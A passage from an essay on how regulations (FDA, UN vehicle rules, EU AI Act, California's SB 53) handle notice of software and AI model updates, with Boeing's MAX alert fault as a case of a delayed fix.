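The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled devices seek approval for future changes in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will make and test them, and their likely risks and benefits. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time. This speeds up improvements, but hospitals can no longer treat a new FDA decision as the sign that a device has changed, so they depend more on the device's labeling. FDA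 guidance advises makers to use the labeling to keep users informed.

The UN vehicle rules come closest to what an overseer needs. Before a remote update, the manufacturer must be able to tell the driver the update's purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long it will take and what will not work in the meantime. Afterwards, the driver must be told whether the update succeeded, what changed and whether the manual has changed. The rules apply in the EU, Japan and other places that have adopted them, but not in the United States. Drivers can still install an update without reading any of this, and the rules do not require them to practice with the new behavior.

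The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that lawmakers have delayed them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. When the duties apply, a provider will have to reassess a system after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it gives the system a new purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. Changes that result from the system's learning do not count if the provider planned for them from the start.

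Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which fits poorly with agents that adapt as they work. An agent that saves a misleading note about a user's preferences may behave differently the next day, even if its provider has changed nothing. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many agents will not count as high-risk. Separate EU rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, require developers to keep documentation up to date for companies that build products on a model, but those companies' users do not receive it.

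SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define "substantially modified", so whether a change requires a new report depends largely on the developer's judgment.

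None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to warn ChatGPT's users about the April 2025 update. ChatGPT is not an aircraft or a car, and in ordinary use it is not a medical device or a high-risk system under the EU Act. SB 53 was not yet law. Even if it had been, a developer expecting only a subtle change in personality could have decided that the modification was not substantial.

### When waiting is dangerous

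Advance notice means leaving the old version in use, which is a bad idea if that version has a serious fault. For a rough example using the box game's payoffs, suppose two weeks' notice would save a user the whole $16 that the incompatible update costs over 1,000 cases. The delay is worth it only if the unfixed fault costs that user less than $1.14 a day. A security hole that could expose a company's customer records costs far more than that on average, even if an attack is unlikely.

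Boeing's handling of another fault in the MAX shows what can go wrong when a fix waits for a larger update. The cockpit should have displayed an alert when the two sensors that measure the nose's angle to the oncoming air disagreed. The alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft because the software tied it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing recognized this in August 2017 but put off the fix until 2020, when it planned to introduce a new model. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a working alert might have led the crew or the mechanics to the bad sensor before the Lion Air aircraft's last flight. Boeing maintains that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe.

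The company could have told airlines in 2017 even if the software had to wait. It drafted a notice but never sent it. A year later, it issued a manual for Lion Air's aircraft that described the alert as though it worked. Pilots who read the manual carefully would have taken the absence of an alert to mean that the sensors agreed.

When a fix to an AI system is urgent, the developer can release it without advance notice and publish a notice at the same time. The notice can say which ordinary tasks may now go differently without describing the vulnerability in a way that helps attackers exploit unprotected copies. Safety fixes often affect ordinary tasks. For example, the re-released Fable 5 was much worse at diagnosing faults from production data, so the engineers who relied on it for that work needed to know at once.

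An urgent fix should also change as little else as possible. If a developer adds a new personality or a new default to a security update, customers have to accept both or neither, and cautious customers have a reason to put off the update. Overseers have even less to learn if the developer goes back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because they already know how it behaves. This works only if the developer has kept that version ready to run and it doesn't have the same fault, such as a security hole.
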